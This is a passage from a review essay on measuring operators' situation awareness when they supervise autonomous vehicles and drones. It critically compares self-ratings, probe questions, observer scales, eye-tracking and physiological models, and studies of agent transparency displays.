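### Why self-ratings and probe scores disagree

Self-ratings mostly don't rise and fall with probe scores, which suggests that they don't measure what people know. Moens and colleagues report that in Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, a few studies found moderate correlations between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. Results for CARS and MARS were inconsistent. In an air traffic control study that Salmon and colleagues summarise, SAGAT detected the difference between an old display and an improved one, but SART did not. Controllers who rated their understanding higher tended to do worse on the comprehension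 and projection questions.

Many of these studies are small, so a lack of significant correlations is weak evidence that ratings and probes are unrelated. With twenty participants, a researcher would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in four. But they would rarely miss one of 0.7, and ratings would need to correlate with probes at least that strongly to replace them.

Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Consistent with this, one study that Moens and colleagues cite found that SART scores rose with people's confidence on QUASA but fell as their accuracy rose. Knowing the outcome also biases ratings. People who did well tend to rate their awareness highly even if they knew little, so a drone operator who cancelled the right track by luck will probably remember having understood the situation. Researchers can reduce this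 bias by collecting ratings before anyone learns how the mission went.

There is no such remedy when operators don't know what they missed. Matthews and Beal point out that soldiers may not know what information they are unaware of. An operator who never saw the false label, for example, has no reason to lower their rating.

SART subtracts demand, so the score falls when the work gets harder, even if the operator knows just as much. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) treated the two as separate in a task with unmanned inspection vehicles, and found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose. SART would probably reflect that drop, but it is likely to overrate the awareness of a bored supervisor, whose workload and awareness are both low.

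One encouraging result comes from train driving, which also has long stretches where little happens. The Low-Event Task Subjective Situation Awareness scale is a self-rating scale for such work, and in one simulator study its scores did rise with SAGAT scores. One study is not enough to rely on, but a scale written for quiet work is a more sensible starting point for drone supervisors than one written for fighter crews.

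### What confidence is good for

Measuring confidence is still useful because people act on what they think they know. According to Moens and colleagues, Endsley argues that people need an accurate sense of their own awareness to monitor automation well and respond when it fails.

Researchers can learn more from ratings and probes together than from either alone. Suppose a new display shows a green border around every drone that the software considers healthy. Operators rate their understanding two points higher than before, but answer no more probes correctly. Judged by ratings alone, the display seems to be an improvement, but it may be dangerous because it has made operators more confident without making them better informed. If probe scores rise and ratings do not, operators might waste time checking things they already know.

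Ratings are also inexpensive to collect. But people give them only once, at the end of a shift, so they cannot show when awareness changed. Moens and colleagues also found no evidence on SART's reliability, which is surprising for such a popular scale.

### The Cranfield experiment

Researchers still use SART to evaluate interfaces for supervising autonomous vehicles. In October 2026, Wang, Xing and colleagues at Cranfield University published *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. They tested whether a vibrating vest could help 18 students and research staff monitor simulated hazards around a self-driving ground vehicle and an autonomous drone.

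Each trial began with about ten seconds of uneventful travel before a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles converged on the participant's own at 15 metres per second. They could come from eight positions on the ground and from fourteen in the air, spread over three altitudes. Participants saw the hazards on screens, felt them through the vest with the screens off, or used both the screens and the vest. Each participant completed three trials in each of six conditions, which combined these three arrangements with two kinds of vehicle. When ready, participants pressed a key and reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. They then filled in SART, on a ten-point scale, and the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard workload questionnaire.

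| Average score | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SART, ground vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| SART, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, ground vehicle | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

SART scores were significantly higher with the vest than with screens alone, and workload did not differ significantly among the three interfaces. Monitoring the drone produced lower SART scores and higher workload than monitoring the ground vehicle. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness.

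The scores for the separate groups of items make this conclusion doubtful. For the drone, switching from screens to the vest raised the average score by 5.5 points. About 3.3 points came from lower ratings of demand, 1.9 from higher ratings of understanding and the rest from supply. People who have no screens to watch may well find the situation less complex, but that doesn't mean they know more about it. Compared with screens alone, the vest alone did not improve understanding by a statistically significant amount, but the vest and screens together did, and this is the more believable benefit.

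SART also followed workload closely. In all six conditions, people who reported a higher workload also rated demand higher, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of ratings by licensed control room operators, in which demand and supply grouped with the workload questions but understanding did not. Higher demand also explains the lower scores for the drone, which averaged 3.8 points below those for the ground vehicle. It lowered them by 4.6 points, and higher supply partly offset this.

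The experiment measured how people rated their awareness, not whether they could have prevented a collision. Participants could not steer or brake, and they had no time limit. A drone 50 metres away at that speed arrives in just over three seconds, but a participant who took ten seconds to interpret the vest's signal could still give themselves a high rating. The team collected participants' reports of the hazards but does not say how accurate they were. Comparing the ratings with these reports and with the times of the key presses would show whether the people who felt more aware really were.

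The vest also never missed a hazard, because the simulator held the location of every one. It would lose this advantage on a real vehicle, where it could vibrate only for hazards that the machine had detected. A supervisor is there largely to catch the hazards that the machine misses. A vest on the drone operator would have stayed still while the software misidentified pipe as a missile launcher, or it would have vibrated to warn of a launcher that wasn't there.

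### What observers score

An observer can notice things that the operator missed. For the Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating Scale (SABARS), an experienced soldier follows one infantry leader through an exercise and scores 28 behaviours from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Strater, Endsley and colleagues (2001) used the scale in simulated urban missions in *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises*. Experienced platoon leaders scored higher on gathering information, following procedures and keeping track of the overall situation. In a study of 14 infantry participants, those with higher SAGAT scores tended to have higher SABARS scores.

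Matthews and Beal then used SABARS and MARS in the field with sixteen cadets at the US Military Academy. They expected the eight platoon leaders to be more aware than the eight squad leaders, who saw less of the mission. The platoon leaders did rate themselves higher, but the observers' ratings showed no difference. The observers may have missed a real difference, or the platoon leaders, who were a year senior, may just have been more confident. There is no way to tell which without probes, and the groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

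The best figures on the reliability of observers' ratings come from fighter squadrons. Bell and Waag (1997), in *Using Observer Ratings to Assess Situational Awareness in Tactical Air Environments*, collected ratings of 238 F-15 pilots from supervisors, fellow pilots and the pilots themselves. A single supervisor's ratings had a reliability of 0.50, while the supervisors' pooled ratings had a reliability of 0.88. For fellow pilots, the figures were 0.60 and 0.97. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it takes about seven supervisors or twenty-two fellow pilots to reach the pooled values. Two supervisors would reach only 0.67, and few employers could assign even two experts to watch one drone operator.

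Ratings of awareness can be highly reliable and still measure something else. The supervisors scored each pilot on 31 items, from discipline to radar skills, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.99, so they hardly distinguished between the items. Fellow pilots' ratings of awareness correlated at 0.98 with their ratings of general ability as a fighter pilot, so they were probably reporting a pilot's reputation. Pilots' ratings of themselves agreed much less with everyone else's ratings of them, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.57.

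The reputations had some basis. Forty of the pilots flew a week of simulated air combat while two retired fighter pilots, who did not know the squadron ratings, scored their awareness. These scores correlated with the squadron ratings at 0.56. But a reputation built over months is weak evidence of what a pilot knows at a particular moment, and an excellent drone operator can still miss one label.

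Medicine has many scales of this kind, including Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons and Anaesthetists' Non-Technical Skills. A trained observer watches a real or simulated operation and scores awareness alongside other skills such as communication. Moens and colleagues report that reliability is often lowest for awareness. With the surgeons' scale, for example, observers agreed well on some skills but poorly on awareness. This is unsurprising, because an observer can hear a surgeon ask for blood but has to guess whether the surgeon anticipated the bleeding. Researchers have often tested these scales against other rating scales, but agreement between two scales may only mean that they share a weakness.

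### The silent supervisor

Surgeons and platoon leaders talk and move, which gives observers behaviour to rate. The drone operator sits alone watching four windows, and for forty minutes should do almost nothing. An operator who is following every vehicle may look exactly like one whose mind is wandering. SABARS allows observers to mark a behaviour "not applicable", and they would have to do so often with this operator.

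Having operators describe what they see as they work would give an observer more to score but, like frequent probes, would also keep the operators alert. Bell and Waag had the better idea of building "trigger events" into the simulated missions. For instance, at a set distance the enemy fighters would turn and dive to break the F-15s' radar contact, and the observers watched how the pilots reacted. For the drone operator, the trigger could be a false label, and the observer would see whether the operator zoomed in on the load, checked the map or carried on as before.

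Trigger events are less useful when the right response is not to intervene. If the software correctly labels a real launcher, the operator will not press the cancel key, whether or not they have checked the label.

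## Gaze, physiology and behaviour as continuous measures

An operator who correctly leaves the cancel key alone gives an observer almost nothing to score, and nobody can freeze a live mission to ask what the operator knows. Sensors can record eye movements and heart rate continuously, without a keypress or a pause in the mission. They would also cover the ninety seconds after the false label, which randomly timed questions usually miss. If the readings tracked awareness well enough, software could warn an operator who was losing track of one of the drones.

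Control inputs are the easiest behaviour to record, but supervisors make few of them. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, also object that defining awareness by performance is circular, since awareness is supposed to predict performance. Most work on continuous measurement therefore relies on eye movements and physiological signals.

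### From a raw signal to an estimate

Suppose a camera under the drone operator's screens records where their eyes point 100 times a second. Software groups these readings into fixations, the pauses in which the eyes take in detail, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. It assigns each fixation to an area, such as one of the four video windows, and calculates features like the number of fixations on the third window in the last minute. A statistical model converts the features into an estimated SA score. To build that model, researchers need many examples that pair the features with a separately measured SA score, usually from probes.

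An error at any step affects all later steps. If the camera is slightly misaligned, the software records glances at one drone as glances at the one next to it, and the model then receives incorrect data.

Some features are useful without a model. Here is an invented minute from the drone operator's shift, thirty seconds after the false label appeared in the third window.

| Window | Fixations | Dwell time (total time spent looking) | Time since last look |
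|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 105 | 42 s | 0 s |
| Drone 2 | 20 | 6 s | 12 s |
| Drone 3 | 15 | 6 s | 41 s |
| Drone 4 | 20 | 6 s | 25 s |

The last column is the most informative. The operator last looked at the third window eleven seconds before the label appeared, so they cannot have read it there. A colleague might have told them about it, and *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* (2021), a study of a simulated medical procedure, notes that one drawback of eye tracking is that it ignores what people hear. Even so, the 41 seconds is a strong warning sign.

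Fixation counts and durations are more ambiguous. Long fixations on the third window could mean that the operator is studying the load, struggling to make it out or staring blankly. In one review that Moens and colleagues cover, distracted drivers made fewer but longer fixations on the areas that mattered.

### Gaze entropy

Gaze entropy summarises how evenly a person spreads their attention. If p is the share of looking time that goes to each area, the entropy in bits is

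H = −Σ p log₂ p

An operator who looks at each of the four windows for a quarter of the time has an entropy of 4 × 0.25 × 2, or 2 bits, the highest possible value for four windows. The operator in the table has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.36 + 3 × 0.33, or about 1.36 bits. An operator who looked at only one window would have an entropy of zero.

More dispersion is not always better. Looking at all the windows equally makes sense while nothing is happening, but once the false label appears, the operator should concentrate on the third window. If they spend 70 percent of the next minute on it and share the rest equally among the others, their entropy is 1.36 bits, the same as when they were absorbed in the wrong window, because the formula doesn't depend on which window gets the attention.

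It also ignores the order in which people look at things. Transition entropy covers this by measuring how unpredictable the next glance is:

H = −Σ pᵢ Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the share of glances leaving area i that go to area j. An operator who always checks the windows in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 has a transition entropy of zero, while one who jumps to any of the other three at random has 1.58 bits. Both can have an ordinary entropy of 2 bits. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*, studied people who direct airport traffic from camera images. In their model, wide but orderly scanning went with higher awareness, although extremely predictable scanning went with lower awareness.

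Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, put 48 drivers through eight simulated journeys in a self-driving car. On each journey, the car issued a takeover request, and a hazard such as a stopped vehicle appeared a few seconds later. The team calculated ordinary gaze entropy over six areas, including the road ahead, the mirrors and the dashboard. After each journey, drivers answered two SAGAT questions, for a score between 0 and 2. Entropy explained 94.9 percent of the variance in scores, but only in the period after drivers had noticed the hazard. The relationship was not significant in the ten seconds before the takeover request, or between the request and the moment drivers noticed the hazard.

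The 94.9 percent describes averages over many journeys, not individual drivers. The published test statistic has three degrees of freedom, so the team fitted the line to five points, apparently one for each possible score. Averaging hundreds of journeys into five points removes nearly all the variation between drivers. The fitted line is also very steep, rising from a score of 0 at about 0.97 bits to a perfect score at about 1.07 bits. A few glances at a mirror could account for that tenth of a bit, on a scale that goes up to 2.58. The timing is also unhelpful, because a warning system needs to detect poor awareness before the driver notices the hazard.

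### Matching gaze to events

A better measure is whether people looked at the right thing at the right time. De Winter and colleagues point out that the same eye movements can mean high awareness in a scene full of important objects and distraction in a scene with few. They tested a score based on this idea against a freeze probe similar to SAGAT.

In one experiment, 86 students watched six dials with moving pointers and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. They watched seven 90-second videos, each with 74 to 115 crossings. The gaze score was the percentage of crossings for which the student looked at the dial within half a second, and the performance score was the percentage for which they pressed the bar within the same interval. After each video, the screen went blank and the students drew where each pointer had been. A drawn pointer counted as correct if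 it was on the same side of the threshold as the actual pointer had been.

Students' gaze scores correlated with their performance at 0.78, and their probe scores at only 0.20. However, the task put the probes at a disadvantage, because the pointers moved at random and gave the students no meaningful situation to remember. The average probe score was 57.7 percent, when guessing would give 50. Each student's score came from 42 drawings, so chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 7.6 points even if all the students had known equally much. The actual standard deviation was 8.6. By this estimate, the probe scores had a reliability of only about 0.2, so they could hardly have correlated strongly with performance or any other measure.

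The gaze score also had a built-in advantage, because students generally had to look at a dial to know when to press. Both scores covered the same second of the same event. De Winter and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether gaze predicts later performance.

For individual crossings, the correlation between looking and pressing fell to 0.31. The correlation across students is higher because each student's score averages hundreds of crossings, which reduces the effect of chance. Like the ratings of F-15 pilots, the gaze score was a better guide to a person's general ability than to what they noticed at a particular moment.

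People can also look at something without understanding it, or even noticing it. When students looked at the dial at the right moment, they still failed to press 39 percent of the time. De Winter and colleagues note that in a sizeable share of road collisions, the driver looked at the hazard but failed to see it. An operator who read the false label and believed it would get a perfect gaze score.

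De Winter and colleagues share the objection that blanking the screens during questioning underrates people who rely on their displays. They cite a planning experiment comparing voice, video and data links, in which SAGAT scores fell as the links got richer. A manager who trusted those scores would have chosen voice alone. With a gaze score, people would at least get credit for consulting the equipment.

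To use such a score outside the laboratory, someone has to decide what the operator should look at. In *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data*, Araluce, Bergasa and colleagues (2022) did this for 20 people taking over from a self-driving car in a simulator. An ordinary camera tracked their eyes after 40 seconds of calibration, and the simulator identified the object at each point on the screen. The score compared the objects drivers looked at with those a supervisor said they should have looked at. The team argue that checking whether a driver's eyes are on the road gives only a rough estimate, because it cannot separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones.

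On a real drone, gaze scores would have the same weakness as the vibrating vest. The software could check whether the operator had looked at each new label. That check alone would catch many lapses, but it would not detect that the operator had overlooked a launcher the software had failed to label.

### Brain, heart and skin

Other sensors might show what happens after a person looks at something. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp from brain activity, and researchers usually calculate the signal's strength in several frequency bands. Heart sensors measure heart rate and its variability, which is how much the time between beats changes. Skin sensors measure sweating through changes in electrical conductance.

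According to the review *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026), EEG and eye movements capture changes within milliseconds, while heart and skin responses develop over longer periods. Moens and colleagues report that the heart's response may not have time to stabilise in short tasks. Measures that require several minutes of heartbeat data are therefore of little use when an operator has only ninety seconds.

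The evidence that any of these signals tracks awareness is encouraging but limited. Moens and colleagues cite a review that found positive correlations between EEG and probe scores in all three studies it covered. Average heart rate rose with SAGAT scores in two studies out of three. For eye tracking, four of ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation with at least one gaze feature. Since researchers often test many features, some of those four results may be due to chance. The features that correlated were ones people largely control, such as where and how long they look, while blinking and pupil size did not correlate with direct measures of awareness. None of the reviews gave reliability figures for any physiological measure.

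EEG also takes effort to collect, though researchers have recorded it outside the laboratory. Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions*, used data from 22 pilots in the air with only six dry electrodes. But they were estimating workload, which is easier to estimate than situational awareness because researchers can raise it by giving people more to do.

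### Models that combine the signals

Researchers increasingly use machine learning to find the combination of features that best predicts awareness. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021) used recordings of 32 people who each watched 33 short videos from inside a self-driving car. After each video, the participants rebuilt the traffic scene, and the team scored how accurately they placed the other cars and judged their speeds. A model using only eye movements produced estimates that correlated with these scores at 0.72.

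However, the videos lasted from 1 to 20 seconds, and one of the features was the number of fixations. People who watch for longer make more fixations and probably also learn more about the traffic. The model may therefore have relied partly on viewing time, which would not help to assess a supervisor who has been watching for forty minutes.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used a wider range of sensors and a task closer to supervision. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) Thirty-one participants, seven of whom had flown aircraft, each spent 24 minutes on a simulated flight deck that NASA designed for non-pilots. They watched dials and warning lights, steered by hand when the autopilot failed, followed radio instructions and switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks within limits. They wore EEG electrodes, eye-tracking glasses, heart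 and skin sensors, a breathing belt and a device that uses infrared light to measure oxygen in the brain's blood.

The simulation stopped every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. They might have to say whether a pump was on (perception), whether the fuel in a tank was rising (comprehension), or whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds (projection). The team adjusted the scores for question difficulty, then averaged each score with the ones before and after it because the result from a single stop was too noisy. This left 300 scores for each level.

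The researchers built their models on 80 percent of the data and predicted the other 20 percent, repeating this until they had covered everything. They report accuracy as

Q² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Sensors | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
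|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six in one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| All six, one model each, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| EEG alone | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Eye tracking alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A Q² of 0.36 means that the typical error was only 20 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. The best result, 0.48, reduces the error by 28 percent. That result may be slightly too high, because the team chose EEG and eye tracking after seeing how well each sensor did on the same data. Comprehension was the hardest level to predict with most of the models, and it is the level at which the drone operator goes wrong by believing the label. Smith and colleagues accept that the models may not yet be good enough for real operations.

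Researchers disagree about what EEG measures. Sekkati and colleagues link it mainly to perception, and link heart and skin signals to comprehension and projection. Moens and colleagues suggest that EEG may offer insight into comprehension and projection, which eye tracking misses. The results of this experiment fit Moens and colleagues' view better, because EEG alone predicted projection much better than perception, and the heart and skin sensors did significantly worse than EEG overall.

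### New trials, but not new people

These figures do not show how accurate the models would be for someone new. Smith and colleagues tested the models on new trials, but the data used to build them included other trials from the same participants. Pupil size and EEG patterns differ from person to person, so the models' accuracy could come partly from these differences. If a participant with large pupils usually scores well, a model can predict a high score for their next trial without detecting anything about their awareness at that moment.

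Averaging the scores makes this problem worse. Each score is an average over three stops, and neighbouring scores share two of them, so the data used to build a model could contain much of what the model was supposed to predict.

As a precaution, the team rejected candidate models whose accuracy dropped sharply when they left out a participant. They also built 50 sets of models on shuffled scores, all of which did worse than the real ones. The results are therefore unlikely to be pure chance. But shuffling scores across the whole group also separates people from their usual scores, so this check can't rule out that the models were recognising individual participants. A better test would leave out a participant entirely, then check whether the model could follow the rises and falls in that person's awareness.

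The same doubt applies to the results of Pan and colleagues, which look much better. Their model combined eye movements with heart-rate variability from 36 controllers and trainees, and it explained 78 percent of the variance in SPAM scores. Each person supplied 20 of the 720 samples, but the team do not say whether they kept each person's samples together when they split the data for testing. Each sample's score also came from the nearest probe question, which is a very small test of what someone knows.

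### Errors inherited from the probes

Probe scores contain errors, so a model trained on them cannot be fully judged by how well it predicts them. If the scores have a reliability of 0.5, half of their variance is noise, and even a perfect measure of awareness would reach a Q² of only 0.5. The scores in Smith and colleagues' study were noisy because participants could get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of 6. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew about 62 percent of the answers. The models may therefore track awareness somewhat better than their Q² suggests.

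More data can average out random noise, but not bias. SPAM scores partly reflect workload, so a model trained on them will learn to detect workload as well as awareness. A model trained on self-ratings will learn to detect confidence. *Impact of Situation Awareness Variations on Multimodal Physiological Responses* (2024), a study of high-speed train driving, used both performance and self-ratings to decide when drivers had high or low awareness. A driver who felt confident and happened to perform well would count as aware, regardless of what they knew about the situation.

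Labelled data are also scarce. Sekkati and colleagues say that most data sets have fewer than 30 participants. They favour methods that first learn general patterns from unlabelled recordings, for instance by predicting a hidden stretch of the signal from the rest. Researchers should then need fewer probe scores to finish the model, but the model will still learn any errors in those scores.

### Other reasons the signals change

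Heart, skin, brain and eye signals all respond to workload and stress, which experiments often change along with awareness. The drone operator's heart may race because they have spotted the false label, or because they have just argued with their supervisor. The train study varied drivers' awareness by making them tired and stressed, so the signals that changed may have been signs of fatigue and stress. To separate the effects of awareness and workload, researchers would need conditions in which awareness changes but workload does not, such as showing or hiding the software's 58 percent probability.

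Boredom makes supervisors particularly hard to monitor. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reviewed 34 articles and concluded that current systems do not reliably distinguish controllers who have too little to do from those who have too much. The two problems need opposite remedies. For example, a bored drone operator might benefit from steering one of the cameras by hand, but this would add to an overloaded operator's workload.

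Light and individual differences also cause errors. An operator's pupils shrink when the drone flies over a bright field, regardless of what the operator is thinking. Moens and colleagues report that eye tracking is less reliable outside the laboratory because the light varies, that age and pupil colour affect the readings, and that the equipment can be uncomfortable for people who wear glasses. Most systems must be calibrated for each person.

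The same feature can also mean different things in different jobs. In Pan and colleagues' model, controllers who looked at each area of the screen more often had lower awareness, perhaps because they were searching without a plan. An earlier air traffic study that de Winter and colleagues cite found that controllers who spent more time looking at important aircraft had higher SAGAT scores. These findings are compatible, since frequent looks can be short, but a model that links frequent looks to low awareness might underrate a drone operator who is conscientiously checking all four windows.

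False alarms would be a serious problem even for a fairly accurate system. Suppose software assesses the drone operator once a minute, and the operator has lost track of something important in 3 minutes of each hour. If the software detects 80 percent of these lapses and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other minutes, it will give about 2.4 correct warnings and 5.7 false ones an hour. Operators would soon learn to ignore it. Sekkati and colleagues recommend using such estimates to support decisions rather than treating them as the truth, showing their uncertainty, and making only gradual, reversible changes in response. The software could avoid much of the false alarm problem by reminding the operator that they have not looked at the third drone since its new label appeared. This reminder would state only what the eye tracker recorded and leave the operator to decide whether it matters.

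## Measuring awareness of the machine itself and of several machines at once

An operator who is reminded that the third drone has a new label knows where to look, but still has to work out what the drone is doing and whether it should be doing it. Unlike a pilot who turns an aircraft by hand, a supervisor has to find out why the machine acted. The supervisor therefore needs to know the machine's mode, goal, confidence and limits, the reasons for its current action and what it will do next.

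The National Academies add that operators have to keep track of whether the data an AI system uses is valid. They also point out that the division of tasks between people and software used to be fairly stable, so people could learn it in training. If tasks pass back and forth during a mission, the operator also has to keep track of who is doing what.

### Questions about the machine

The probe techniques can measure most of this with new questions and no change in procedure. These example questions are for a freeze thirty seconds after the false label appears.

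| Level | Subject | Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Mode | Is drone 3 searching, following a vehicle or returning to base? | Drone's log |
| Perception | Goal | Which item on the target list is drone 3 pursuing? | Drone's log |
| Comprehension | Reasons | Why did drone 3 leave its lane? | Drone's log |
| Comprehension | Confidence | Is the probability of drone 3's label above or below 75 percent? | Drone's log |
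| Comprehension | Limits | Which of these four loads does the software mislabel most often? | Earlier tests of the software |
| Projection | Next action | What will drone 3 do in the next two minutes if nobody intervenes? | Simulator, run forward |

An operator could answer every question about the road correctly and get all six of these wrong, or the reverse, so a researcher should score the two sets separately.

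*Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, 2014) describes a US Naval Research Laboratory simulator for supervising several drones, with SAGAT-style and SPAM-style probes built in. During freezes, operators report where the vehicles and their objectives are and where the vehicles are going. While the mission is running, they answer questions by chat about its present or future state. These questions would reveal that an operator had lost track of a drone, but an operator could answer them correctly without knowing why a drone had left its lane.

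Questions about why the machine acted are the hardest to mark. If a written rule sends a drone after any vehicle labelled "launcher", the log contains the reason. But the label may come from a neural network, and even its engineers may not know which features of the vehicle produced it. The researcher then has to mark the operator's answer against the explanation shown on the screen. That tests whether the operator read the explanation, which may not be the real reason.

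Researchers can also infer awareness of the machine from how people respond to its advice. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report, applies signal detection theory to this, counting it as a hit when someone accepts correct advice and a false alarm when they accept wrong advice. Suppose the software labels 40 vehicles and gets 30 right. An operator who accepts every label is right 75 percent of the time without knowing anything about the software, so researchers have to look at the responses to the ten wrong labels to see whether the operator can tell when to doubt it.

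The same report distinguishes reliance from compliance. In its terms, an operator who consults only the software relies on it heavily, and one who follows its suggestions complies with it. A drone operator who checks the map and then accepts the software's label shows low reliance and high compliance. Other researchers define reliance as taking no precautions when an alarm stays silent. To test this kind of reliance, a researcher would need a real launcher that the software failed to label.

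### The transparency model

Before asking what operators know about a machine, it makes sense to ask what the display lets them know. Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. An "agent" here is a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, sorts the information into three levels:

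- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it predicts, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty of these predictions.

The SAT levels resemble perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe what is on a screen, which can show all three while the operator looks elsewhere. The levels also don't build on each other. In Endsley's model, comprehension depends on perception, whereas Chen and colleagues say that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. With ninety seconds left, "sending coordinates in 60 seconds" may be more useful than an account of how the software classifies vehicles. But a reason like "long cylinders on a flatbed" is short enough to read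 and informative enough to raise a doubt.

Chen and colleagues expect a good transparency display to lower trust in an unreliable agent and raise it in a reliable one, so a study that reports only higher trust has not shown that the display works.

### What happens when the display shows more

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper by Chen and others, reports the most direct test of the model. The test used a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each used four versions of its display. The simplest showed level 1 information. The others added the main motive for the robot's actions, then its predictions, then its uncertainty.

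Researchers asked participants SAGAT-style questions about the robot. Participants predicted its future state better when the display included predictions. They also understood its reasoning better with the predictions than with the motive alone. Answers about its current state did not differ among the displays, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Workload stayed about the same.

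Some of this mostly tests whether people read the display, since those who can see a robot's predicted use of resources should answer questions about its future better than those who can't. The improvement in comprehension is more interesting because it came from information that belongs to a different level of the model. Perhaps people use a robot's predicted outcome to work out why it is doing something. The effect was modest, accounting for about 6 percent of the variance in comprehension scores.

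Two experiments in the same paper measured how well college students used advice from a software agent when choosing between its plans for several unmanned vehicles. In the first, by Mercado and colleagues, the students were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when the display showed all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Performance was again best with the most information, but people responded significantly more slowly, presumably because they had more to read.

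In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations. Greater transparency improved SA without adding workload, and at the comprehension level it cancelled out the negative effect of complex traffic. However, when the display showed the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned. The team warn designers to take care with time-critical uses. In the drone case, a display that added fifteen seconds of reading would use up a sixth of the available time, although it might save more than that if the operator no longer had to work out the mistake alone.

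Giving supervisors some information can help them, but adding more can also cancel that benefit. In Wright, Chen and colleagues' *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. One group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and another saw both the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. The study measured complacency by how often people accepted bad suggestions, which is a more definite meaning than the one Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choice of routes. Adding the age of the information returned performance to about the level seen with no reason, and people also reported more trust.

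An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, because the fog may have cleared or spread. The result therefore counts more against ambiguous details than against detail in general. In a second experiment, participants could also see information about the alternative route, and RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency. People who could check a suggestion for themselves seem to have needed an explanation less.

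Other results are more mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, nine of which measured SA. Some found an improvement and others found none. In one that found none, a robot explained its turns by naming the obstacle it had detected. SA did not improve when the robot added that it was turning to avoid a collision, which people could probably have guessed.

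The choice of measure also affected the results. An experiment with a helicopter crew working alongside drones used both SAGAT and SART, and only SAGAT showed a benefit from transparency. In 12 of the 17 experiments, the participants were students or other people without expertise in the job. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, by Skraaning and Jamieson, reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. Transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components. In one of these experiments, operators rated their SA higher when spoken feedback covered both what had failed and why. In the third experiment, an agent took over whole procedures and had its own displays. Operators with those displays showed no better SA, and according to van de Merwe and colleagues they detected fewer deviations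 in the process. The agent's displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. The drone operator could make the same mistake by reading the software's explanations instead of looking at the truck, which would settle the question.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment very close to the four-drone case. Ten certified drone pilots each managed four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. In half the trials, an automated assistant showed the risk to the mission on a scale from 0 to 100, recommended responses and explained itself when the pilot typed "why". In each trial, either one drone's battery drained too fast or bad visibility affected all four.

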